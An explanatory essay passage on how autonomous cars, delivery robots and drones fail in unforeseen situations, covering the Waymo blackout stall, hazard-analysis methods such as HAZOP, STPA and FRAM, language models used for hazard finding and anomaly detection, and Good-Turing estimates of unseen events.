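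Marking a region as having a power cut need not make the cars less safe. Suppose that on a normal day one traffic light in 10,000 is out, and that the software mistakes one working light in 10,000 for a dark one. About half of the lights that look dark are working, so it is wise to have a person check. If a power cut puts out nine lights in 10, only about one apparently dark light in 90,000 is working. Within an accurately marked region, the same camera image is therefore much stronger evidence that a light is out, but the marking may be wrong near the region's edge, where some lights may still have power.

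Waymo told city legislators in March that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. SFCTA adds that the company had given its hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by priority. Since July 2026, state law has required operators to connect emergency crews with a person within 30 seconds, so the 53-minute call would now break the law.

The blackout update deals with only one cause of mass stoppages. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

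Waymo stopped all service in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Withdrawing the fleet early helps whatever the cause of the trouble, but only if someone foresees it, which is possible with a forecast storm but not with a substation fire.

### Why copies of one program fail together

Multiplying the chance of a failure per trip by the number of trips gives the correct average number of failures, but doesn't show whether they happen one at a time or all at once. In an interview with Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Philip Koopman says that human drivers each react in their own way, whereas computer drivers "all react the same way". When the software cannot handle a situation, every deployed car has the same fault, which engineers call a common cause failure.

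Koopman points out that even if 98% of a company's cars get something right, the remaining 2% of 1,000 cars is still a lot. If each car has an independent 2% chance of getting stuck on a given day, an average of 20 will get stuck, the number will seldom be below 10 or above 30, and a modest support team can manage. If instead a single condition stops every car and occurs on 2% of days, the average is still 20, but no cars get stuck on 98 days out of 100 and all 1,000 get stuck on the other two. A team that can rescue 30 cars would leave 970 stuck on each of those two days.

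The San Francisco case fell between these extremes. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, so identical software did not make every car stall. But it made them all prone to request confirmation in the same situations, so requests rose across the fleet at once. Because the cars shared the same supervisors, many short hesitations became long ones. Cars with different software would also have jammed if they had depended on the same small group of supervisors, while identical cars that needed no confirmation would have kept moving. To prevent such failures, a company therefore also has to examine what its cars share besides software, including staff, telephone lines, maps and charging stations.

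### The delivery robots that blocked a Chicago pavement

On Monday, 31 August 2026, a woman running in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocking the pavement. The date comes from ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A Coco robot had broken a bus shelter in the city that March.

In ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco blames a "sidewalk deployment error" that made several robots reroute at the same time as they left their station for the day. Coco says its staff cleared the robots within minutes, corrected the routing and added safeguards. It has not said whether the error was in a software release or in how staff sent the robots out.

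Rerouting is sensible for one robot, but several that start from the same place with the same map and information are likely to choose the same detour, and a pavement has little room for them. If they then treat each other as obstacles, they may all reroute at the same moment again. Computer networks avoid a similar problem by making each device wait a random time before retrying. Coco could do the same or let its robots leave one at a time, but it hasn't described its safeguards.

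Chicago is a purer case of copies getting in each other's way than San Francisco, because the robots needed only the same instructions and the same narrow space, without any remote supervisor being overloaded. The evidence for it is much thinner, consisting of a short video and the company's own statement.

### Whether a power cut is foreseeable

Waymo called the power cut a "novel challenge". The city replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes "will happen", whatever companies call them, and it is clearly right that the power cut itself was foreseeable. Waymo had a rule for dark traffic lights and had used it in earlier power cuts, but the company was surprised by how the rule affected its remote supervisors when a large fleet applied it for hours.

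Others had foreseen this too, at least in general terms. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants, and Goodall had published his calculation. The city also had a small precedent on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline and got an effective response only after the mayor sent a text.

In Aven's terms, the overload was an unknown known if Waymo's planners had never considered it, or an event judged negligible if they had considered it but trusted the rule's good record. The second seems somewhat more likely, because the company knew how the rule had performed in smaller power cuts. That record was misleading because those power cuts were too small to reveal the danger, just as early experiments with natural gas used too little gas to explode. The fleet had also outgrown the rule.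 Fortune reports that Waymo was on pace for 14 million rides in 2025, more than triple the previous year's total, and the company later said it was adapting the rule to its "current scale".

Coco's error is harder to classify because the company has revealed so little about it. Traffic planners have long known that drivers with the same information crowd onto the same detour, so the error was at most an unknown known.

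### Harm, emergence and the right action

The Chicago robots inconvenienced a few pedestrians. The harm in San Francisco was more serious, but the city's filing lists no death or injury caused by the stalled cars. A 40-minute delay to an ambulance could easily have been fatal, and the filing does not record what happened to the patient. Judged by actual harm, the power cut was not a black swan. Koopman told Fortune to imagine the same failure in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. That scenario is plausible because earthquakes cut power and start fires, and the fleets are growing.

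San Francisco is the clearest example of emergence among the cases so far. The fire, the cautious rule, the size of the fleet, the limited staff and the evening traffic were each ordinary or at least familiar. With a tenth as many cars, the same supervisors would probably have answered in time, and nobody would have noticed the rule's weakness.

A single car was right to stop at first and request confirmation. After a minute or two without an answer, it would have done better to take its turn as at any four-way stop, or to pull over clear of the intersection if its software was too uncertain to cross.

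The company's decision about when to suspend service was more important. Koopman calls the episode an "operational management failure" and says Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo's incident manager, Sam Cooper, said at the March hearing that the company had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Its staff had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when power would return, which proved too optimistic. Waymo could have avoided leaving passengers in a dark street by finishing the trips under way and accepting no new ones when the requests began to pile up, almost an hour before it suspended service.

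## Searching for such scenarios before they happen

Waymo knew how its rule for dark traffic lights had worked in small power cuts, but not what would happen when hundreds of cars applied it for hours. Engineers look for gaps like this through hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants expected the evidence for an inspection robot to include systematic hazard analysis. On railways, they also wanted developers to account for trespassers, whom human-operated systems can often manage better than autonomous ones.

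Al-Shareefy and colleagues designed their 2024 method to find what an ordinary hazard analysis overlooks. Their case study, also on a railway, is Eagle Nest, an autonomous security drone with a docking station. It patrols the tracks and must recognise and avoid hostile drones.

### Three relations and three effects

The method describes a system as a set of interactions, each with a source, which acts, and a sink, which the action affects. The source can relate to the sink in three ways, adapted from a theory of power in organisations.

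In a control relation, the source directly causes something to happen. The drone's guidance system, for example, sets the priorities of its flight controller. In an influence relation, the source works through something else, so the result is less certain. The guidance system influences the propulsion by controlling the flight controller. In an appreciation relation, the source has to allow for something it can neither control nor influence, as the flight controller does with the wind.

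The action's effect on the sink is supportive, obstructive or neutral. A warning that helps a pilot is supportive, and a laser that dazzles a camera is obstructive.

### Four changes to a known interaction

The analyst takes a known interaction, changes part of its description and tries to imagine a situation in which the new description would be true. Al-Shareefy and colleagues use an aircraft system that warns the pilot of collisions to explain the four possible changes.

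Changing the type turns influence into control. The system normally advises the pilot, but a pilot under stress might depend on it entirely and obey it even when that is unsafe.

Changing the direction swaps source and sink. Weather normally affects the warning system, so in the reversed case the aircraft would affect the weather. This makes sense if "weather" includes weather data, which a software bug or a cyber attack on board could falsify.

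Changing the effect can make a helpful system obstructive, for example if the system restricts the pilot's manoeuvres in crowded airspace so much that landings are late. It can also make the system neutral, such as when the system enters a diagnostic mode in flight and stops giving warnings.

Changing everything at once produces a scenario in which the pilot controls the warning system's sensitivity. The analyst then has to ask whether pilots should have that control and whether an attacker could exploit it.

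The procedure requires one scenario per change, so four per interaction. With three types, two directions and three effects, an interaction has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible descriptions, 17 of them different from the original. Five of the 17 change one element (two other types, one other direction, two other effects) and four change all three. The procedure does not cover the remaining eight, which change exactly two elements.

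### From detecting a laser to reflecting it

The case study starts from a danger the authors had already found using the method in *AIC approach for intelligent systems requirements elicitation* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024), which is based partly on HAZOP, an older technique for hazard analysis. Local people might shine lasers at the drone to disorient it, so the authors required the camera to turn away from any laser it detects and then return to its original position.

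Al-Shareefy and colleagues split this requirement into five interactions and choose one, "the camera system perception detects laser attack light". The source is the camera's perception, the sink is the laser attack and the action is "detect". The type is appreciation, because the camera can detect the laser but can't respond to it. They class the effect as obstructive.

They then change only the type, from appreciation to control. "Detect" no longer fits, because detecting a beam doesn't control it, so they replace the verb with "reflect". Finally, they imagine how a camera could reflect a laser. The camera's lens might have a reflective coating, and the drone might turn the lens to send the beam away.

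This is an odd result for a safety method, because it reads more like an idea for defending the drone than a danger. It also conflicts with the original requirement, since the lens has to face the laser to reflect the beam, and the requirement is for the camera to turn away. An engineer could also ask whether reflected light might dazzle a train driver, although a curved lens would spread the beam, but the paper doesn't discuss this. The change of type was only a prompt, and somebody still had to think of the hazard.

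The paper has one sentence on the reverse case, in which the laser "detects" the camera. It interprets this as attackers adapting to the drone's defences, which seems the more useful idea. Someone who learned that the camera turns away from lasers could use a laser to point it elsewhere while an accomplice crossed the fence.

### The four changes at a police cordon

Al-Shareefy and colleagues open their paper with the delivery robot in Hollywood but never apply the four changes to it. The following illustrative attempt, which does not come from their paper, starts from the interaction "police tape stops the robot". The tape is the source and the robot is the sink. The interaction's type is control, assuming the software has a rule to stop at tape, and its effect is obstructive.

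| Change | New description | Scenario it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Type: control becomes influence | The tape affects the robot only through its remote supervisor | The supervisor sees the tape on a video feed and wrongly decides that the robot may pass |
| Direction | The robot acts on the tape | A wheel catches a loose end and pulls the tape down, which opens the cordon to a crowd |
| Effect: obstructive becomes supportive | The tape helps the robot along | The tape has emptied the pavement behind it, so the planner prefers that route and enters through a gap |
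| All three | The robot indirectly helps the tape | Onlookers stay behind the waiting robot, the police come to rely on it as a barrier, and it drives off |

These are reasonable questions to put to a design team, and the scenario from the change of type resembles the mistake that Serve described. But none of the scenarios includes the cameraman. To include him, the robot would have to act on the tape (a new direction) through another person (a new type) and still weaken the cordon (the same obstructive effect). That is one of the eight descriptions with exactly two changes.

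Starting instead from "a bystander ignores the robot" would find the helper immediately, because changing the effect from neutral to supportive suggests a bystander who helps the robot through the tape. But an analyst who has thought of putting a bystander at the cordon has already worked out much of the scenario. Having seen the video also makes an analyst more likely to choose that starting point.

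### The evidence for the method

Al-Shareefy and colleagues write that their method can find scenarios "that conventional models might overlook". They work through only the change of type in full, and only for one interaction in one system. No other team analysed Eagle Nest with a conventional technique, so nobody knows whether such a technique would have missed the reflecting lens. The published record of Al-Shareefy and colleagues' earlier paper lists STPA, another established technique, among those they planned to compare with their method.

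Al-Shareefy and colleagues did make one comparison in their companion paper on detecting other aircraft from a camera image. They listed 104 factors and compared their results with those of a team that had considered weather, aircraft type, time of day and region. The factors they added include birds, drones, fog, raindrops and the position of the sun relative to the camera. Birds are a real addition, but fog and rain are arguably just weather in more detail. The comparison also tests only their way of listing factors, because that paper doesn't use the four changes.

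The Hollywood incident is not evidence for the method either. Both papers appeared in 2024, more than a year after the video, and use the incident to explain the problem. Neither paper counts the scenarios the method missed, or the useless ones an engineer would have to read and discard.

A fair test of the four changes would cost relatively little. Researchers could describe a delivery robot to several teams that had never heard of its accidents, and give each team the same number of hours. One team would use the four changes, another an established method, and another no method. The researchers would then count how many of the real accidents each team had anticipated and how many scenarios it had listed.

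### HAZOP, STAMP and FRAM

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, as a structured form of team brainstorming from the 1960s. The team goes through a design and combines each intended function with guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse". Applied to "stop at the tape", the word "late" suggests a robot that halts only once it is inside the cordon. Al-Shareefy and colleagues object that HAZOP needs clear, direct interactions between components, and that the guide words may not mean much for other kinds of interaction. A defender of HAZOP can answer that the words are only prompts, and that a team that includes a police officer could apply "reverse" to a cordon as easily as to a pipe. Al-Shareefy and colleagues also weaken this objection by recommending the guide words as an aid to their own method, since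 "reverse" serves almost the same purpose as their change of direction.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis based on STAMP, an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The central idea, as Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, then ask what happens if each control action is missing, given when it is unsafe, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for too long or too short a time. Al-Shareefy and colleagues object that this takes comprehensive modelling and may miss users and surroundings that have no direct connection to the control structure. Supporters reply that the diagram includes human operators. For the robot in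 Hollywood, analysts would have to ask what happens if the supervisor approves a crossing when it is unsafe. That question covers the mistake Serve described, even if nobody thinks of a cameraman. Leveson and John Thomas also say that STPA finds more causes than older methods and takes less time, but they are judging their own method. The objection about modelling applies equally to the four changes, which, as their authors concede, rely on an accurate model of the system.

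The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Its users describe how the performance of everyday tasks varies and look for ways several small variations could reinforce each other. Al-Shareefy and colleagues think this is hard to apply to highly technical systems, where less depends on human performance. One could reply that machines vary too, since a camera detects less in the dark just as a supervisor notices less when tired. The power cut in San Francisco looks like a good subject for FRAM, because more frequent requests and slower answers together turned short hesitations into a traffic jam. But the method helps only if the analysts think of varying both at once.

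### Language models as hazard finders

Thorough hazard analysis is slow. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can need 80 entries for unsafe control actions and 320 for loss scenarios, the ways those actions could lead to a loss. They call this growth exponential, but it is linear, at 16 loss scenarios per control action. The list is still long, but a language model can draft one in minutes.

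Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a control diagram and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. On review, 78% of the control actions and 98% of the loss scenarios were correct and useful. However, the system came from the public handbook on STPA, so the worked example may have been in the model's training data. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on such uses in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* and warn about public test cases for this reason. The studies they reviewed also report that models repeat themselves, write generic entries and miss rare hazards. Missing rare hazards is a serious weakness in a search for black swans.

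Models that worked without human help did worse. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues had four models analyse the same piping diagram. All four produced worksheets that scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet, of which about 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell and Sujan found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not use systems thinking or follow up on their earlier answers when they carried out STPA and FRAM without human help.

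Some of these failures may disappear with better models and tools. Tetteh and colleagues built software that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of error. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The researchers also ran the tool on its own design to see how many of the 29 safety principles they had written for it would emerge from the analysis. A strong pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15. But the tool creates slots only for controllers in the diagram, so it would still miss a cameraman whom nobody had drawn.

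Judging hazards seems harder for models than describing them. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2026 on 1,000 car-industry cases of unintended acceleration. The models were good at naming the people at risk, but the best one scored 0.261, where the maximum is 1, at assigning the safety class that determines how strict the engineering must be. A few simple rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The models often left out details such as a downhill road or the distance to the car in front.

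Asking the models to reason step by step made them underrate hazards more often. Of the cases that experts had put in a safety class, the models rated 41.0% as needing no special measures, up from 14.9%. A company that trusted those ratings would have a written description of each of these hazards and would still have judged it negligible.

A simulator can check some scenarios without human judgment. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, had language models lay out obstacle courses for a simulated robot, which had to visit up to 20 numbered tiles in order. They compared 512 of these courses with two sets of 512 random ones, running each course 50 times. The models' courses caused more failures and collisions. In the hardest course, which had obstacles crowded around the start, the robot ran out of time in 15 of 50 runs and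 hit obstacles 89 times.

Part of this advantage probably came from the models usually choosing the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random courses often had fewer. Random courses with the same maximum numbers would have made a better comparison. The models also kept repeating patterns such as circles and blocking lines, so they covered less of the arena than random placement did. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods. Neither can produce an event that the simulator doesn't model, such as someone lifting the tape.

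Even a good list of hazards can do harm if engineers read it too early. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that a model's list narrows what people look for, because checking it feels productive and searching beyond it does not. As an invented example, suppose an engineer working alone finds 60% of the hazards and a model independently finds 40%. Together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76%. If the engineer reads the model's list first and then finds only 30% of what it missed, the total is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%, slightly less than the engineer would have found alone. Siddique offers a theory rather than an experiment, but engineers can easily take the precaution of writing their own list before they see the model's.

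### Listing what nobody has foreseen

Whether a scenario is unforeseen depends on the team and the date. A method can therefore find scenarios that a team had not thought of until then, although they stop being unforeseen once listed. Hodge and colleagues describe their results as moving scenarios from Area 3 of ISO 21448 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 2 (known and hazardous), where engineers can deal with them.

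In practice, though, a team cannot tell how many scenarios it has missed. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has identified every failure that could lead to harm. A team with 320 scenarios has done more work than a team with 20, but the extra 300 may be variations on the same few ideas.

A long list also forces a team to dismiss most of its entries. If a dismissed scenario happens, it counts as an event judged negligible rather than an unknown known. That is some progress, because colleagues can question a dismissal that has been written down. After an accident, the dated list also shows what the company knew beforehand.

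Some effects are discovered only when people watch the machine at work. *Autonomics* (2019) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that repeats its path so precisely that it wears down the floor or the grass. No single trip involves an error, so an analyst looking for errors would probably miss the problem. A simulation could reveal the repeated path, but someone watching it would still have to realize that the path would wear down the ground.

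### Estimating what remains unseen

Statisticians can estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. The method goes back to Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company's robots have logged N = 10,000 unusual encounters, and staff have sorted them into kinds, such as a goat on the pavement or a fallen scooter. Some kinds occur hundreds of times, but N₁ = 300 kinds occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is

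N₁/N = 300/10,000 = 3%.

To see why, we can shuffle the 10,000 encounters. The last one is the first of its kind only if that kind occurs nowhere else in the record, which is true of 300 encounters. Each encounter is equally likely to come last, so the chance is 3%. The chance is almost the same for encounter 10,001.

The same result follows from probabilities. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in N encounters is the sum of N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹ over all kinds. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Dividing the first sum by N gives almost exactly this chance, whatever the individual probabilities are. Simple frequencies would mislead here because they give every unseen kind a probability of zero.

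Deployment usually exposes a system to many more inputs than testing does, as Clymer and colleagues point out, so even a small percentage matters. If 3% of encounters were of a kind not seen in testing, another 10,000 encounters would bring up to 300 new kinds, though somewhat fewer in practice because some of these kinds would recur.

The estimate assumes that the next encounter comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A log from Los Angeles would give the wrong figure for Miami Beach, and a log from 2019 would not have predicted how many people would wear masks in 2020. The estimate also assumes that encounters are independent, which may not hold if, for example, one street festival fills the log with kinds of encounter that each occur once and never return.

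The result also depends on how staff sort the encounters. If "animal" is a single kind, the goat doesn't count as new once a robot has met a dog. If white and brown goats are different kinds, N₁ rises. If every encounter is its own kind, N₁ equals N and the estimate is 100%. The company has to fix its categories in advance, preferably so that encounters of one kind call for the same response. The estimate will be too low if the robots fail to detect some encounters.

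Even when these assumptions hold, 3% is only the combined probability of all the unseen kinds. It could consist of 3,000 kinds that each occur once in 100,000 encounters. It also doesn't show how serious they would be. All of them might be harmless objects such as garden ornaments, or one might be deadly. The company could apply the formula to dangerous kinds alone. If three of the 300 kinds encountered only once were dangerous, the chance that the next encounter is both new and dangerous would be about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But three is too few for a reliable estimate, and a company that has had no dangerous encounters would get an estimate of zero, which would be falsely reassuring because most companies have a clean record before their first disaster.

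Taleb holds that nobody can compute the probability of a black swan from past data. The rarer an event is, the fewer observations there are of it, and the more the estimate depends on a model that may be wrong. Part of this objection doesn't apply to the Good-Turing estimate, because it needs no assumption about how common different kinds of event are and gives no probability for any particular event. But it assumes that the future resembles the record, which Taleb disputes, and it can't estimate the size of a harm that has never occurred.

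The estimate is more useful for frequent, minor surprises. If a company used fixed categories and found a share of 3% in Miami Beach and 0.3% in an equally long trial in Los Angeles, it could expect about ten times as many new kinds per 1,000 encounters in Miami Beach and assign more supervisors there.

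## Acting correctly in a situation nobody foresaw

No matter how long a team searches, its machines will meet situations nobody listed. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write that robots cannot rely on constant human supervision to resolve each one. The machine then has to decide without a rule written for the case, and under the 2024 definition of an unforeseen emergent scenario, it is expected to decide correctly.

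### What makes a decision right

A decision could be right because it serves the designer's purpose, because the law allows it, or because a reasonable person would have made it. These standards usually agree, but they may not in one case from *Autonomics*, where a passenger urgently asks to get out of a driverless car that has no safe place to stop. The car's purpose is to serve its passengers, which suggests it should stop, but the law may forbid stopping on a motorway. A reasonable driver would probably ask what was wrong, then carry on to the next exit if the passenger felt sick but pull over at once if they smelled smoke.

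A system's stated purpose is a weak guide on its own because designers write it for the situations they have in mind. *Autonomics* uses a broader standard, in which decisions should match what the users would have wanted. This still leaves out people who are not users, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car.

Written law gives an autonomous system rules to follow, but sometimes the safe action is illegal. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) ranks six aims for an experimental driving system: human life, avoiding collisions, protecting vulnerable road users and emergency vehicles, traffic law, completing the trip, and comfort. The system may break traffic law only to serve the three aims ranked above it, so it may cross a lane marking to avoid a crash but not to save time.

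Marron and colleagues compare the machine with a reasonable person. They point out that when an unexpected event has hurt somebody, a judge will consider what a reasonable person would have done. This standard is the most useful of the three here because it needs no rule for the particular event, but it fits machines imperfectly. Software can start braking sooner than any driver, so a standard based on human reactions is too low for it. The same software may be unable to meet the standard when it has to interpret a gesture that any adult would understand. That limitation hardly excuses the company, which chose to put the machine on the street.

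*DriveJudge* (2026) compared automatic rules for scoring driving with human judgment. It took clips in which human drivers had scored badly under the rules and asked annotators whether the driving followed reasonable practices in the circumstances. The annotators labelled 10,732 segments, and only 15.3% of the two-second windows taken from these counted as failures. The rules had evidently given low scores to a lot of driving that people found sensible.

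In Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), raters score several possible paths for each scene. Every path starts with 10 points and needs at least 6 to count as safe and feasible. One criterion is whether the car reacts in time. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) had at least 11 people judge a boat's possible manoeuvres, and counted a manoeuvre as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it. Both schemes allow several right answers for one scene, which seems closer to a court's reasoning than requiring a single correct path, although raters have more time to think than a driver does.

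### The principles of Marron and colleagues

Marron and colleagues believe machines can handle unexpected events because people often do. Their paper opens with a television picture from Japan in 2011 of drivers turning their cars around just after meeting a tsunami wave. They derive a list of design principles from such behaviour, including these five.

Engineers can program general rules in abstract terms, such as slowing down when a situation is not understood. They separately define which sensor readings count as "not understood" and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a highway would reduce its speed, whereas a delivery vehicle on a factory floor might stop at once.

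**Probing.** Suppose a large unknown object blocks the factory vehicle's narrow route. The vehicle could look up similar images and prod the object gently to find out whether it is just an empty cardboard box. To do this, it may need an arm or extra sensors that its ordinary deliveries don't require.

**Noticing that an action is failing.** At a 2015 robotics competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, a robot from MIT tried to step out of a vehicle that was apparently still moving, began to shake and fell over. If it had detected the motion or the shaking, it might have stopped.

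An autonomous system can respond to a situation nobody foresaw by copying others. If a driverless car finds its own lane empty and a long queue in the next lane, it should probably join the queue, because the other drivers seem to know that the empty lane is blocked.

Designers have to decide beforehand whom the machine contacts for help, what skills that helper needs and what information the machine sends. If the machine gets stuck without a connection, even a printed sticker could help passers-by identify and alert the owner.

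The researchers compiled the list from discussions with scientists and professionals and added to it after a workshop for students. They argue for the principles but do not test them, and the principles can conflict. A motorist who followed the rule to slow down in front of the tsunami might have drowned, but one who followed the rule to get away from danger would have had a chance. General rules save the designer from listing every event, but the machine still has to classify what it meets. To choose between these two rules, for example, it has to recognise the wave as a danger.

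The other principles have limits too. A robot can prod a cardboard box, but it shouldn't prod a person asleep under a blanket. Copying others works when they know more than the robot does, but a robot surrounded by identical robots would only repeat their mistake.

### When stopping is dangerous

The simplest general response is to stop. Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain* describes a way to trigger a stop without a list of dangers. The perception system predicts what it should detect next, for example where a forest track continues, and compares this with what it then detects. If the two differ, it first tries another way of perceiving the scene, perhaps with a different algorithm. If the mismatch is large and lasts, the machine performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre to reach a safe state. Such a check might have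 flagged the towed pickup in Phoenix.

But Fraunhofer IESE also notes that robots climbing a hill or working in disaster response cannot easily stop without severe consequences. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safer stop. A machine may also stop because it has misread the scene. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) simulated a car that encountered stop signs pictured on billboards and traffic lights carried on a truck. The simulated car stopped somewhere unsafe each time, such as in the middle of an intersection or on a freeway.

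Staying put is often wrong at sea too. Christensen and colleagues had raters judge 40 harbour scenes, including fires and people in the water, and the raters accepted staying put in only 45% of them.

A machine usually stops because it cannot interpret its situation, but it must interpret the situation at least partly to determine whether stopping is safe. Designers can partly solve this problem in advance, for example by marking railway crossings and fire station exits on a map as places where a car should never wait. The map cannot show temporary dangers, such as a person lying under the car.

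### Handing the decision to a person

A remote supervisor can understand a situation that the machine cannot, but needs time to do so. Under a draft code of the International Maritime Organization, an autonomous ship would have to detect that it has left its operational design domain, enter a predefined fallback state, notify the operator and let the operator take control at any moment. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments with highly automated inland vessels that suggest operators need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified scenarios, and a survey suggesting that crews of ordinary merchant ships may need minutes.

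In 20 seconds, a boat moving at one knot travels about 10 metres, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 280. A person can therefore take over a slow boat or a sidewalk robot in time to help. In traffic, a car's software has to handle the first seconds alone, and the supervisor can usually help only once the car has stopped.

Supervisors also do worse when they have more to watch. In a controlled study cited by Christensen and colleagues, operators performed worse with three vessels than with one, and whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond also affected the outcome. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Waymo's supervisors only answer questions, but the San Francisco power cut still overwhelmed them.

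People also make mistakes when they have time, as Serve's supervisor apparently did at the police cordon. *Autonomics* lists inattention, confusion and indecision among the human failings that a machine asking for help must be able to handle. The machine cannot treat every answer as correct, or wait indefinitely for one.

### Language models as anomaly detectors, 2023 and 2024

Elhafsi and colleagues used a language model to try to give the machine some of the supervisor's general knowledge. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so they can draw on information about things that a particular robot has never encountered. The researchers studied "semantic anomalies", in which familiar objects appear in a misleading combination. For example, traffic lights on a truck had confused Tesla's cars. The cars had correctly identified the traffic lights, so checking the object detector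 alone might not have revealed a problem.

Twice a second, the monitor used an object detector to turn the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "a traffic light on a truck". It then put the list into a prompt for a language model, which reasoned about whether anything in it might make the car behave unsafely.

In simulation, the monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies but raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations. At two observations a second, that is one false alarm about every 2.3 seconds, far too many if each one stops the car. With perfect descriptions of the scene, the monitor caught every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%, so the object detector caused many of the errors.

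The scoring was lenient, since a single alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a catch. But leniency does not explain the result, because a conventional detector that looks for visually unusual images caught only 48% under the same scoring, with false alarms about as often (21%). A robot would also need a separate check for the object detector's own errors, because the language model detected only 9% of them. Another conventional method detected 80%, but it gave false alarms almost half the time.

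A year later, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addressed the delay in getting an answer from a language model. Its system, AESOP, combines a fast detector with a slow reasoner. The detector turns each observation into a vector and compares it with stored vectors from normal operation. The simplest anomaly score is the negative cosine similarity to the closest stored vector, so it is close to −1 if the robot has seen something very similar before and higher if it has not. Engineers set the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of normal observations, say 95%, stays below it.

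An alarm starts the slow reasoner, which decides whether to carry on or take one of several prepared escapes, such as landing in a field. Until the reasoner's answer is due, the planner keeps the robot on a course from which it can still reach every escape. A drone, for example, would slow down and descend a little without committing to a landing place.

In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner reached the escape the language model chose every time. A planner that ignored the delay reached it 23% of the time, and one that started looking for an escape only after the danger had appeared reached it 15% of the time. These figures do not measure whether the chosen escape was the right one. In a separate test with written scenes, GPT-4 correctly judged in 90% of cases whether an anomaly called for an escape.

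The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average when the researchers timed it for their real drone. They flew the drone with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, which took 3.1 seconds. In driving simulations, a version of the fast detector that compared camera images directly raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary observations. The rate rose to 57% when its stored images came only from other routes, because it flagged unfamiliar streets as strange events.

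### Reasoning models in rare scenes, 2025 and 2026

Newer systems put the reasoning into the driving model. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces a written explanation and a path for the vehicle. NVIDIA's model, presented in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters in simulation. It took 99 milliseconds to answer in a test car, so the approach is not inherently slow.

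Christensen and colleagues tested general-purpose models from 2025 on their 40 harbour scenes, some of which they had edited to add a hazard. The scenes showed a diver's flag, a person overboard, a fire or an improvised sign, with 10 scenes of each. The first test scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it described the hazard, what the hazard implied and what to do. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored only slightly higher, at 0.87, and took 59 seconds, about ten times as long. GPT-5 also judged the answers, which may have favoured OpenAI's models, although it was not shown which company's model had written each answer.

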